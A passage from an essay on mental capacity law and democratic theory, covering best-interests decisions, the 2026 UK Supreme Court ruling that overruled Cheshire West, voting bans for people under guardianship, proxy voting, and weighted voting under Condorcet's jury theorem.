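When a person fails the test, the law gives someone else the power to decide for them, which is called substituted decision-making. In many countries a court appoints a guardian, whose power may cover most of the person's life and last for years. The English system works mainly one decision at a time. Whoever provides the care or treatment chooses what is in the person's best interests, and the Court of Protection decides if there is a serious dispute. The court can also appoint a deputy to handle continuing matters, such as the person's money. Relatives, carers and health workers make most best-interests decisions without a judge, and researchers have found that some rely on their own values and others on what they think the person wants.

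A substitute could instead use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen. If a man who had gambled cheerfully all his life lost capacity after a stroke, a substitute using this standard might place a bet for him, while one following his best interests would probably keep the money for his care.

Substituted judgment lets people keep their own values, including foolish ones. It works best when the person once made similar decisions and left evidence of how they made them. Ben has had his disability all his life, so there are no decisions from before it to use as evidence. Asking what he would choose without the disability means imagining someone with a different life and perhaps different preferences, including about dogs.

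The English standard includes elements of substituted judgment but does not adopt it in full. Under the Act, a substitute must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence their decision if they had capacity. Jackson quotes an earlier Supreme Court case in which Lady Hale said that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the patient's place. But the patient's likely view is one consideration among several, including their medical, social and psychological welfare.

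English judges once used substituted judgment when they made wills for people who could not make their own. In *In re P (Statutory Will)* (2009), the judge Kim Lewison held that the 2005 Act had replaced this test with best interests. He allowed courts to consider, as part of a person's best interests, how others would remember them after death, although they could no longer benefit from it.

### How much the person's wishes weigh

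The Act lists the factors a substitute must consider but does not rank them. In *In re M; ITW v Z and Others (Statutory Will)* (2009), another case about a will, the judge James Munby held that the wishes of someone without capacity are always significant but have no fixed weight. He said the same person's wishes may carry great weight on one topic and little on another.

Munby then listed some of the circumstances that matter. The nearer the person is to having capacity, the more weight their wishes should in principle receive. Courts should also consider how strong, consistent, rational, sensible and practicable the wishes are, and how the person would feel if they learned that their wishes had been overridden. The crucial factor, he said, was whether the court could accommodate the wishes within its overall assessment of the person's best interests.

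On this approach, reasoning ability can affect the weight of Ben's wishes twice, through how far he is from having capacity and through how sensible his wishes seem. The crucial factor also looks circular, because a person's wishes are supposed to help the court decide what is best for that person, but the court gives them weight partly according to how well they fit what it thinks is best.

Jackson took a different view in *Wye Valley*. Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing psychotic illness, had a severely infected foot. He was likely to die within days without an amputation and might have lived for about three years with one, though the doctor who gave that figure called it a "very approximate guess". He had refused the operation for about a year. He heard angelic voices that told him whether to take his medication, believed that his leg would get better if he could use it, and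 became agitated and ended the conversation whenever anyone tried to discuss his options. Jackson found that Mr B clearly could not weigh the medical evidence, so the decision passed to the court.

The hospital trust argued that the wishes of people without capacity deserve less weight in principle, and that Mr B's deserved very little because they were so closely connected with the illness that had taken away his capacity. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, disagreed about the weight but also came down narrowly in favour of operating. A psychiatrist did too, though he said that in the end he did not know where the balance lay.

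Jackson accepted the trust's argument only to the extent that Mr B's refusal was not decisive, as a capable person's would have been. But he held that once a court has to decide what is best for someone, there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight the person's wishes can have. He said that a finding of incapacity is not an "off-switch" for someone's rights, and that it would be wrong to apply "any automatic discount" to a disabled person's point of view. He added that losing control may feel even worse to people who already have little of it.

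Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked with him for more than an hour. Mr B said that he was not afraid of dying and did not want to go into a nursing home, where he would most likely have gone after the amputation. Staff would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and then keep him sedated for some time. Jackson declined to imagine what Mr B would want without his illness and beliefs, which he thought no more meaningful than imagining "an unmusical Mozart". He refused to authorise the amputation.

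The two judges differ mainly over whether being further from capacity is in itself a reason to give someone's wishes less weight. Neither fixes a weight in advance, and several of Munby's other factors would have supported giving weight to Mr B's wishes, since they were strong, consistent and distressing to override.

The best argument for Munby's sliding scale is that someone close to capacity probably understands more of the facts, and so is more likely to want the same thing after learning the rest. This is a reason to discount wishes that depend on factual mistakes. But Mr B's refusal did not depend on his mistaken belief that his leg would heal, since he also told the judge, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." It therefore seems better to check what a wish depends on, as Jackson did, than to use the person's distance from capacity as a shortcut.

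Mr B was calm about death partly because the angels had told him he was going to heaven. Jackson treated this as faith, but another judge might have called it a delusion, and Jackson accepted that delusions can sometimes justify giving a person's wishes less weight.

A court can also give a person's wishes real weight without making them decisive. Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, notes that Jackson gave Mr B's wishes significant weight, but as part of a best-interests decision. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, was then proposing that courts follow a person's wishes unless they had good reason not to. Jackson thought this would only start arguments about what counts as a good reason.

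### Cheshire West and the acid test

The law also has to decide when to check on people who lack capacity. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to deprive people of their liberty only through a lawful procedure, and gives them the right to challenge it in court. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a deprivation of liberty has three elements: confinement in a restricted space for a significant time, no valid consent, and some state responsibility.

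Imagine that Ben lives in a care home. Staff lock the front door, supervise him all day and go with him whenever he leaves. He can't compare this home with the alternatives, so he lacks the capacity to decide where to live. But he likes his room and says so.

Until June 2026, courts deciding whether someone without capacity was deprived of their liberty disregarded whether the person liked where they lived. In *Cheshire West* (2014), which concerned three people without capacity known as P, MIG and MEG, the majority of the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test": people are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote that this applied even to a pleasant home, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". Judges and officials also took the decision to mean that someone who lacks capacity to decide on a placement cannot validly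 consent to it.

The test was meant to protect people. If someone met it, their deprivation of liberty needed formal authorisation, which involved an independent assessment in a care home or hospital and a court order elsewhere. New Law Journal's *Cheshire West test overruled* puts the number of people treated as deprived of liberty in England and Wales at about 400,000 a year.

### The 2026 ruling on valid consent

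In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether Northern Ireland's health minister would breach Article 5 by issuing a revised code of practice. The revised code would say that people who lack capacity to decide on their care can still validly consent to confinement through their current wishes and feelings, as long as they do more than acquiesce.

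Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) report in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the Attorney General challenged only the rule about consent and thought the court could leave the acid test alone. The UK health secretary argued that the acid test was wrong too. On 2 June 2026, seven judges unanimously held that the minister could issue the code, and they overruled *Cheshire West*. They used their power to depart from the court's own precedents because they found that the 2014 decision was wrong, had caused practical difficulties and unjust costs, and was holding back the law. Public authorities cannot appeal to the European court in Strasbourg, so no authority that lost under the acid test could ask that court to correct it.

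The judges found six errors in *Cheshire West*. Supervision, control and not being free to leave matter, but they are not enough by themselves to establish a deprivation of liberty. The 2014 majority had also ignored whether the person objects, how normal the setting is, what the restrictions are for, and whether the person's own physical or medical condition is what prevents them from leaving. Finally, it had wrongly treated people without legal capacity as unable to give valid consent. Courts must now weigh all the circumstances together and, in hard cases, compare them with imprisonment in a cell.

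The argument about consent is that "valid consent" comes from the Strasbourg court's account of what a deprivation of liberty is, so its meaning does not depend on any country's test of capacity. It also differs from a waiver of a right, which must be free and fully informed because the person gives up protection that would otherwise apply. Valid consent helps to determine whether there is a deprivation of liberty in the first place, so what matters is how people understand and experience their situation. Someone who is aware of their surroundings, has a basic understanding of their living arrangements and shows acceptance of them can therefore consent.

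The judges also appealed to dignity, as Hall (2026) emphasises in the case note *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. They thought whether a place feels like a supportive home or like detention is a basic part of human experience, and saw "no good reason to disregard or discount" the person's own view. This resembles Jackson's refusal to apply an automatic discount, but it goes further because Mr B's wishes were one factor in a judge's decision, whereas a person's acceptance of a placement can now decide whether Article 5 applies.

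The distinction between deciding and accepting is plausible. Choosing between care homes means comparing places, costs and risks, and Ben might be unable to do that but still know whether he is happy where he is. Even if he accepts a home, someone else still decides where he lives, in his best interests.

Kelly and colleagues describe how the court applied its approach to the people in the 2014 case. On that approach, neither MIG nor MEG was deprived of her liberty. MIG lived in a family-style placement and was happy there. MEG lived in a small residential home run by the National Health Service. She took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. The judges thought that she was happy there, that the medication had not stopped her from forming a view, and that the restraint was for her own or others' protection. They left P's case open. MEG's case suggests that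 a person can give valid consent even under quite heavy restrictions.

### When the person's view is in doubt

The court said, however, that nobody should infer valid consent when there is "serious doubt" about what someone thinks. Silence can count as tacit consent only if the person understands the situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object. Compliance counts for less if sedatives could be suppressing objections. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reprints passages in which the judges acknowledged that some people communicate only through sounds or gestures, and that carers can misuse sedation and restraint even in a person's own home.

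This limit helps people whose views are unclear, but does much less for people who cannot express any. The judges held that someone in a minimally conscious state, or too profoundly disabled to form any wish to leave, is generally not deprived of liberty, because nobody is preventing that person from doing anything. Kelly and colleagues also point to a passage that seems to let a substitute's view of the person's best interests replace the missing consent in some cases, although no party had argued for this for adults.

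### The charities' objection

Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had argued against the change in court. They said it is often difficult or impossible to tell what someone without capacity wants, so carers should not treat a lack of objection as consent. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association in *Rule of law* that people who communicate without words may be misunderstood. Others may accept a placement under pressure, or because they depend on their carers and are afraid to say what they want.

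After the ruling, Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* set out the consequences the charities feared. Once officials classify someone as consenting, the person loses the independent reviews, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid that came with a deprivation of liberty. The charities warned that abuse would then be easier to miss, especially where staff work behind closed doors. They added that some people who seem content have never known a life without heavy restrictions.

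The judges replied that ignoring everyone's views because some people's are hard to determine would be crude and would create an arbitrary threshold. They said it would also impose intrusive and unnecessary assessments on people who can say they are content. They noted that people in care have other protections, including external reviews by qualified professionals. They understood why the 2014 majority wanted to guarantee regular checks, but did not think this justified stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty".

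The court has a good answer to the claim that nobody's acceptance should count. Its answer to the worry about checks is weaker, because acceptance and objection have different effects. If Ben says he hates the care home, he gets an assessment of whether staying there is in his best interests, though not a right to leave. If he says he likes it, there may be no independent assessment. Mistaking contentment for objection therefore wastes an assessor's time, but if Ben's fear is mistaken for contentment, the mistake may go undiscovered. The rule about serious doubt reduces this risk only if somebody notices a reason for doubt, and the people best placed to notice are often those running the home.

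The state could respect Ben's acceptance and still send someone independent to check on him. The judges had little room to design such a check because they were interpreting Article 5, but Parliament could create one.

In *The Discipline of Reasons*, the legal academic Craig Wells (2026) objects to the idea of consent itself, arguing that a finding of incapacity is a finding that the person can neither give nor withhold valid consent to the arrangements. This seems too quick, because the capacity test concerns the ability to make an informed choice, while the Supreme Court was asking whether a person accepts their present situation. Still, it is generous to call it "consent" when someone is content with the only place on offer.

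Wells's stronger argument relies on an old Strasbourg decision about three destitute Belgian men who had asked the police to detain them. The European court held that liberty was too important for them to lose Article 5's protection just because they had given themselves up. In a later case it added that this applies especially to people who are legally incapable of consenting. The UK judges cited that principle but reasoned that people without legal capacity may still understand and accept their situation. The European court had treated incapacity as a reason for greater care, and Wells finds it perverse that incapacity now allows a weaker kind of consent to count. The court's distinction between waiving a right and not needing it explains how the two positions could be consistent, but it does not fully explain why a capable person who asks for detention should keep a protection that Ben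 loses by seeming happy.

### Official guidance and the first cases

The ruling took effect immediately. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) published guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), on 15 June and updated it on 22 September. In the June version, DHSC expected far fewer authorisations in the long run but advised caution in the meantime. Existing authorisations could stay in place until someone reviewed them, and staff were to refer a case for an authorisation or to the court if they doubted that consent was valid.

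DHSC told staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and suggested they ask, "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" To answer, staff may need to visit several times, read the care notes and talk to relatives. They should also watch for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. This addresses much of what worried the charities, though it still relies on staff to spot the problem. Northern Ireland has separate advice in the Department of Health's *Interim Guidance for Practitioners in relation to Deprivation of Liberty* (2026). In July, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the health secretary to pass on concerns about the change and ask how the government would respond (*Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”*, 2026).

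The early cases have not made the boundary much clearer. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity Report*, discuss the first reported case, *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, in which the judge thought it "very likely" that P was deprived of liberty. P's situation appeared to have fewer of the relevant features than that of MEG, who the Supreme Court had said was not deprived of liberty. Ruck Keene and colleagues find the two decisions hard to reconcile and warn against treating the Oxfordshire decision as a precedent.

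One easier case involved a pregnant woman whose hospital care plan allowed up to six staff to restrain her, with medication if necessary. She was likely to object, and the hospital trusts accepted that this would be a deprivation of liberty even under the new approach. Harder cases involve people like Ben, who live under close supervision and seem content. One case on the new test is going straight to the Court of Appeal, according to a note that Mental Capacity Law and Policy updated on 29 October 2026.

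## Losing the vote for lack of mental capacity

A judge's decision about where Ben should live mainly affects Ben's own life, while an election decides things for everyone. Ben has one vote among millions. In many countries he could lose it if he were found to lack mental capacity, and his values would then not count in the election at all.

People lose the vote in two main ways. Under an automatic ban, anyone with a guardian loses it, even if the judge who appointed the guardian asked only about money or medical care. Under an individual ban, a judge must first find that the person lacks the capacity to vote.

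### The rules in US states

Federal law lets US states remove voters for "mental incapacity" but, as the National Disability Rights Network's *Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* points out, does not define the term. The Bazelon Center, a legal advocacy group for people with mental disabilities, sorts the resulting state laws in its 2026 guide:

| Who loses the vote | Number of states |
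|---|---|
| People under guardianship, or whom a court has found incompetent in general | 14 |
| People under guardianship whom a court has found unable to vote | 21, plus the District of Columbia |
| People who are "non compos mentis" (not of sound mind) | 4 |
| "Idiots", "insane persons" and similar old categories | 7 |
| Nobody, on grounds of disability | 10 |

The state figures add up to 56, so some states fall into more than one category. The laws about "idiots" are so hard to apply that officials rarely enforce them. Attorneys general in some of the 14 states with a general ban have interpreted it to let people under guardianship vote if they have the capacity to do so. That may be partly why Mother Jones (2024) listed only seven states, including Virginia and Missouri, where people under guardianship had no voting rights.

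The main objection to automatic bans is that they treat a person's need for a guardian as proof that the person can't vote competently. The Bazelon Center describes people who got a guardian when a psychiatric crisis left them unable to look after themselves, and who still have one although they understand elections well. Judges at guardianship hearings rarely ask about voting. JD Supra reports that in 2024 an Arizona appeals court found the state's process for removing Annette Wood's vote unconstitutional. Wood, a 63-year-old woman with dementia, needed a guardian for financial and medical decisions.

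Individual findings avoid this mistake, but even in states that require them, generally only people under guardianship have to show that they can vote. Some election officials have also invented their own tests, such as an examination for people who live in institutions. Others want to check voters against guardianship records. In July 2026, Wisconsin's highest court refused to give a group called Wisconsin Voter Alliance access to such records, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court protects privacy and rights of voters under guardianship* (2026) by Law Forward, which had filed a brief against the group.

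### What a test of voting capacity asks

One influential test a judge could use to decide whether Ben can vote is the Doe standard. It takes its name from a 2001 case in Maine, in which a federal judge overturned a ban on voting by people under guardianship, as The New York Times (2024) recounts. Under the standard, people can vote if they understand the nature and effect of voting and can make a choice. Ben would need to know that people choose a governor by marking ballots and that the candidate with the most votes wins. He would not need to follow the candidates' policies or give good reasons for his choice.

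Paul Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish built an interview on the Doe standard, the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting (CAT-V). The interviewer asks the person to imagine that it is election day and two candidates are running for governor. The interviewer first asks what people will do to choose a governor and how anyone will know who has won. The person then hears what each candidate stands for and picks one. The interviewer also asks about the reasons for the choice, which the Doe standard does not require.

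*Examining Voting Capacity in Older Adults with and without Cognitive Decline* summarises results for people with Alzheimer's disease. In the designers' own study, people with very mild to moderate disease kept an adequate ability to vote, while people with severe disease did not. A later study found that this ability varied greatly among people with moderate disease. Another found that dementia affected the ability to choose a candidate least, and damaged understanding and reasoning more.

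In an Israeli study of 56 psychiatric inpatients, 33 scored high and 23 scored low, according to *An assessment of voting knowledge and related decisions amongst hospitalised mental healthcare users in South Africa*. The researchers separated high from low scores with a statistical method that looks for clusters, not with an argument about how much a voter needs to understand. All 12 healthy people in the comparison group scored high, but 12 people are too few to show how many ordinary voters would score low.

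These studies are good evidence against automatic bans, because many people with a serious diagnosis pass. They don't show that a low scorer's vote would fail to express what the person wants, and the finding about choice suggests that it sometimes would express it.

Maryland has a lower threshold than the Doe standard. A person under guardianship loses the vote only if a court finds clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot communicate, even with help, a desire to take part in voting. The Appellate Court of Maryland's *In the Matter of William Pughsley* (2025) reprints the questioning of a man with an intellectual disability whose parents are his guardians. The trial judge told the parents they could not help him answer. He said he wanted to vote, voting was important and Obama was his favourite president. He named Joe Biden when asked for a Republican who might run for president,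 and he did not answer when asked why voting mattered to him.

The judge refused to let him vote because he had not shown a "base level of understanding of the political process". The appeals court held that she had added a requirement that was not in the statute, and that she should have let his parents help him communicate. It sent the case back for a new decision. The designers of the CAT-V found that the desire to vote did not depend on voting capacity, so some people who would fail the Doe standard can vote in Maryland.

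### What the European court allows

A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to hold free elections. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man with manic depression. A Hungarian court had placed him under partial guardianship, noting that he looked after himself adequately but sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, so he could not take part in the 2006 elections.

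The judges in Strasbourg accepted that a state may try to restrict voting to people who can assess the consequences of their decisions. Kiss had conceded this, so they did not have to defend it. But they ruled against Hungary because its ban applied to everyone under partial guardianship, whatever their abilities. The ban covered 0.75 per cent of the voting-age population, which the judges thought significant. They also held that a state needs very weighty reasons to restrict the rights of a group that has suffered considerable discrimination. They did not say Kiss had to get his vote back, since a narrower law might still have excluded him.

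In Denmark, people under guardianship lost the vote in national elections only if a court had removed their legal capacity. A court had removed Martin Rosenlind's to keep him from getting further into debt. He worked on a reception desk, read a newspaper and watched the news twice a day, and nobody had assessed whether he could vote. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights still upheld the ban, holding that the Convention does not require a separate assessment of voting capacity. It gave weight to the small number of people affected, 0.046 per cent of those of voting age, and to the care with which Denmark's parliament and courts had reviewed the rule.

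This fits poorly with the purpose of the ban, because running up debts is poor evidence that someone cannot vote. From 2016, Denmark let people in Rosenlind's position vote in local and European elections. Parliament chose these elections because it thought the constitution allowed it to go no further, not because people were better able to vote in them. United Nations disability experts called the judgment a "major, but hopefully temporary, disappointment" (United Nations, 2021), and Inclusion Europe's *Voter suppression?* (2021) reports that the court's Grand Chamber rejected an appeal.

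The European Court of Human Rights' *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021) concerned an individual voting ban. A mother had asked a Spanish court to extend her guardianship of her daughter, M., who was about to turn 18, but to let M. keep the right to vote. The judge examined M. and took that right away. He said he did so because she was very easily influenced and did not understand the consequences of voting, not because she lacked political knowledge. Three higher Spanish courts agreed with him, and the European court found no violation. By the time it ruled, M. could vote, because Spain had abolished all such bans in 2018.

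The European Court of Human Rights returned to automatic voting bans in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), apparently its latest ruling on the subject. Bulgaria had barred a man under partial guardianship from voting. According to both sides, people under partial guardianship made up only 0.014 per cent of potential voters, a smaller share than the excluded group in Denmark. The court saw no need to decide whether the figure mattered. It found a violation because there was no sign that Bulgaria's parliament had ever weighed the ban's benefits against its harms, and because judges had no way to consider voting separately from guardianship. But nobody had separately assessed Rosenlind's ability to vote in the Danish case either. The two rulings differ largely because of how Denmark's law graded guardianship and how carefully Danish institutions had reviewed it, neither of which affected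 what Rosenlind could do.

### The UN committee's opposite view

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects individual bans as well. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), it considered complaints from people with intellectual disabilities who had lost the vote under guardianship. It held that taking away someone's vote because of an actual or perceived intellectual or psychosocial disability is discrimination, even after an individual assessment. A judge who takes away someone's vote by the procedure Strasbourg approved in M.'s case would therefore violate the disability convention as the committee reads it.

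Judge Paul Lemmens, who dissented in M.'s case, thought the European court should have followed the committee. The majority had looked at national laws and replied that European states did not agree on an unconditional right to vote, and that most seemed to allow restrictions based on mental capacity. Lemmens looked instead at what states had promised, and pointed out that 45 of the 47 members of the Council of Europe had ratified the disability convention, though some with reservations. National laws are slowly moving towards the convention. In 2014, only seven of the EU's 28 members guaranteed the vote to everyone. In 2019, FRA, the EU's rights agency, found that about a third had no restrictions based on mental capacity.

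A government can satisfy both bodies by abolishing its bans, as Spain did. The European court permits individual bans but does not require them, so whether to keep them depends on whether the arguments for them are sound.

### Competence and manipulation

Voters decide for other people as well as themselves. If Ben refuses an operation, he bears most of the consequences, but if he helps elect a reckless government, everyone bears them. So the state has a reason to care about his competence that doesn't depend on protecting him from himself.

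The bans that courts are most willing to accept exclude too few people to do much good. In December 2017, about 1,850 people in Denmark had lost their legal capacity. Their votes could have changed a national result only if it was extremely close and they mostly voted the same way. A ban that excluded far more people would also exclude many competent voters, as Hungary's probably did. Voters predict what policies will do, but they also judge how much those policies matter to them. If a candidate wants to close Ben's bus route, Ben can know how much the bus matters to him without knowing how the council pays for it.

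Manipulation was part of the reason for taking away M.'s vote. If a carer tells her which candidate to choose and she obeys, the carer has in effect voted twice. The Maryland judge similarly worried that William Pughsley's parents would pass off their decision as his. This is a real risk, especially in a care home where one member of staff could help dozens of residents fill in their ballots.

A ban prevents that second vote, but it also means that M.'s own view never counts. The disability convention relies instead on secret ballots and on help from someone the voter has chosen. These protections can conflict, because a helper who marks the ballot knows how the person voted. But the Bazelon Center warns that some people cannot vote without help, so restricting it would exclude them. Punishing the manipulator or providing an independent helper would usually be fairer than taking the vote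 from the person being manipulated. The case for a ban is strongest for people who have no view of their own to protect and will follow any instruction.

### Respect, and voters who face no test

Losing the vote can hurt a person even if their vote would not have changed the result. Rosenlind told a Danish court that he felt like an outcast from society. Lemmens quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that people excluded in this way "do not count" and that others do not regard them as fully equal citizens. He adds that an election is supposed to represent the different groups in society, and a parliament chosen without disabled voters has less reason to notice what they need.

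Hungary's government compared people under guardianship with children, whom states bar from voting without insulting them. It conceded that some children would be mature enough to vote. Kiss answered that assessing every child would be an unreasonable burden, whereas adults under guardianship already have individual hearings at which a judge could ask about voting. Another difference is that an age limit treats people equally over their lives, since nearly all children grow up and get the vote, whereas Ben might never get it.

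Defenders of bans have a harder time explaining why other voters face no test. The lawyer for Pughsley's parents argued that their son knew about as much about politics as the average American. Many people who confuse the parties vote without anyone testing their knowledge. In M.'s case, Spain's Constitutional Court addressed this point by saying that the judge had used her lack of knowledge as one piece of evidence about how far her mental faculties had developed, and had not required her to know anything.

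That answer explains why M.'s ignorance might mean something different from a bored voter's, but not why the state investigates only one of them when both may vote without understanding the consequences. Testing everybody would remove the inequality, but it would let officials decide who may vote them out of office and would invite proposals to give educated people extra votes. Testing nobody avoids both problems, and it would admit so few additional voters that the harm to elections would probably be tiny. On balance, it seems better to abolish the bans, including the individual ones.

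### Letting a guardian cast the vote

Abolishing a ban does not help someone who cannot form or communicate a political view. Nussbaum has proposed that a guardian should vote for such people. According to Kasim Khorasanee and Matilda Carter's *Supported Voting* (2021), she distinguishes three kinds of case. Some people could vote if polling stations made adjustments, such as help for voters who have trouble reading. Others have clear views but can communicate them only to a few people they trust, who can pass them on. A guardian would choose how to vote, in the person's interests, only where neither kind of help is enough.

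Lemmens supports proxy voting because, unlike a ban, it keeps to "one person, one vote". But his proxy would follow an interpretation of the person's will and preferences, while Nussbaum's guardian follows the person's interests. If a woman has shown no sign of caring about disability spending but is plainly distressed by cruelty to animals, a proxy might vote for animal protection, while a guardian might vote for higher disability spending if they thought that was best for her.

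Khorasanee and Carter object that asking a guardian to vote in the person's interests leaves the guardian too much freedom. One guardian could vote for more disability services, another for tax cuts that might help the whole economy, and a third against the party promising the services because it manages money badly. All three could say they were serving the person's interests. With nobody checking, a guardian could cast both votes for his or her own interests.

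If Ana cast Ben's vote on household matters as well as her own, she would have two of the three votes and Carla could never outvote her. In a national election, one extra vote hardly matters, but guardians as a group may differ from other voters, and the rule would double the influence of any views or interests they share. A guardian could avoid having a second vote by sharing one with the person in their care. Rosenlind's fellow applicant, Tomas Strøbye, said he had done this for years with his mother, who was his guardian. They did not always agree about politics, and he found the arrangement humiliating.

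Nussbaum replies that many people vote badly or under someone else's influence, so guardians are not unusual in making mistakes. But Khorasanee and Carter point out that a person who votes foolishly has at least made the choice himself. They compare the guardian to an enlightened monarch, who might weigh all his subjects' interests fairly and still not treat them as equals.

Khorasanee and Carter propose that an aide should instead work with the person to develop a political preference and then cast the vote. The aide would not be the person's carer, and someone else would regularly check the aide's work. McMahan and the philosopher David Wasserman have criticised this kind of collaboration, arguing that when a disability is very severe, the result belongs to the helper, just as a suit is the tailor's work however well it fits. Khorasanee and Carter answer that a customer still chooses the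 fabric and the buttons. Their reply works for someone whose love of music or animals can guide the aide, but not for a person who gives no sign that bears on any political choice, because the aide would then be choosing everything.

For that person, an unused vote seems better than one cast by a proxy. Spain's 2018 law comes close to this. It gives everyone the right to vote with whatever support they need, provided they vote "knowingly, freely and voluntarily". A person who never does so stays on the electoral register, and no one else gets a second vote.

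## Giving more weight to better judges

A voting ban leaves each person with either a full vote or none. Some philosophers would instead let nearly everyone vote but give more votes to people with better judgment. A serious mathematical argument for this starts from a theorem that defenders of democracy often use.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that all the voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

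The philosopher Thomas Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, gives figures for voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A majority is right 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11, 84 per cent in a group of 23 and 98 per cent in a group of 101. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up right.

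Real voters are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to one another may still believe the same lying witness, and then they tend to make the same mistake. Adding voters who rely on the same evidence cannot make the majority more reliable than that evidence.

Real voters also differ in ability. Mulligan imagines three jurors whose chances of being right are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Two of them do better than a coin toss, but the three jurors' majority verdict is right only 47 per cent of the time. When abilities differ this much, the theorem no longer supports giving everyone one vote.

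### The most accurate weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their votes. Suppose the voters are independent, the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, and both mistakes are equally bad. The most accurate rule then gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1−p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right, and picks the side with the greater total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) restate this result and give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*.

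If a voter is right with probability p, their odds of being right are p/(1−p). Someone with p = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so a "yes" from that person makes yes nine times as likely as no. A "no" from someone with p = 0.6 makes no 1.5 times as likely as yes. If the votes are independent, their odds multiply, so five such voters make no about 7.6 times as likely as yes, and six make it about 11.4 times as likely. Since 9 falls between these figures, the best guess is still yes when five of these voters oppose the first voter, but it becomes no when six do.

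Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can add weights as it would add votes. The better voter's weight is 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of 0.405. Five of the others total 2.03 and six total 2.43, so it takes six of them to outweigh the better voter.

| Chance of being right (p) | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | even | 0 |
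| 0.6 | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that their vote for one side counts in favour of the other. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal near the top of the scale, where going from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles a voter's weight.

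Weighting judges' votes can give better results than following the best judge. Mulligan describes a patient who must choose between two treatments with advice from four interns, each right 60 per cent of the time, and a specialist who is right 75 per cent of the time. If each doctor has one vote, the patient picks the right treatment 73.4 per cent of the time. Always following the specialist raises this to 75 per cent. The best weights raise it to 76.3 per cent, because they let the interns overrule the specialist when all four disagree with her.

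Unequal ability doesn't always call for unequal votes, though. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the conditions under which the best weighted rule matches an ordinary majority vote. If three people have chances of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 of being right, their weights are about 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Any two of them outweigh the third, so giving each person one vote is the most accurate rule.

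### The vet's bill and the dog

Suppose the housemates want to know whether a dog's vet bills will come to more than £600 a year. Ana, who used to work at a vet's, has a 0.9 chance of being right, and Ben and Carla each have a 0.6 chance. If each has one vote, the majority will be right 79 per cent of the time. The best weights are 2.20 for Ana and a combined 0.81 for the other two, so the household always follows her and is right 90 per cent of the time. Ben has little reason to mind, since he wants the correct answer too.

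Ana gets this weight because she knows about vets' bills, and general cleverness would not have been enough. If the question were whether the neighbour's dog barks at night, and Ben's bedroom were next to the neighbour's garden, the same formula would give Ben more weight.

Now suppose they vote on whether to get a dog. Ben votes yes because he wants one, and Ana votes no because she doesn't. A voter can have a chance of being right only if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the voters, and here both may be right about what they want. Giving Ana more weight would bring the result closer to her wishes without making it more accurate. Whether Ben wants a dog does have a right answer, but it depends on Ben's own attitude, which Ana can guess at but Ben's vote is meant to express.

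Nitzan and Paroush accept this limit on their theorem. They write about people with "identical objectives", and *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* defines a correct choice as the one that best serves norms the experts already share. Mulligan also separates such cases from ones in which a group must find a fair compromise between competing preferences. He considers it an open question how far politics resembles each.

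A defender of weighting could point out that people make mistakes about their own interests. Ben, for example, might vote to get a dog and then hate walking it in January. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which voters judge what is best for themselves and can be wrong.

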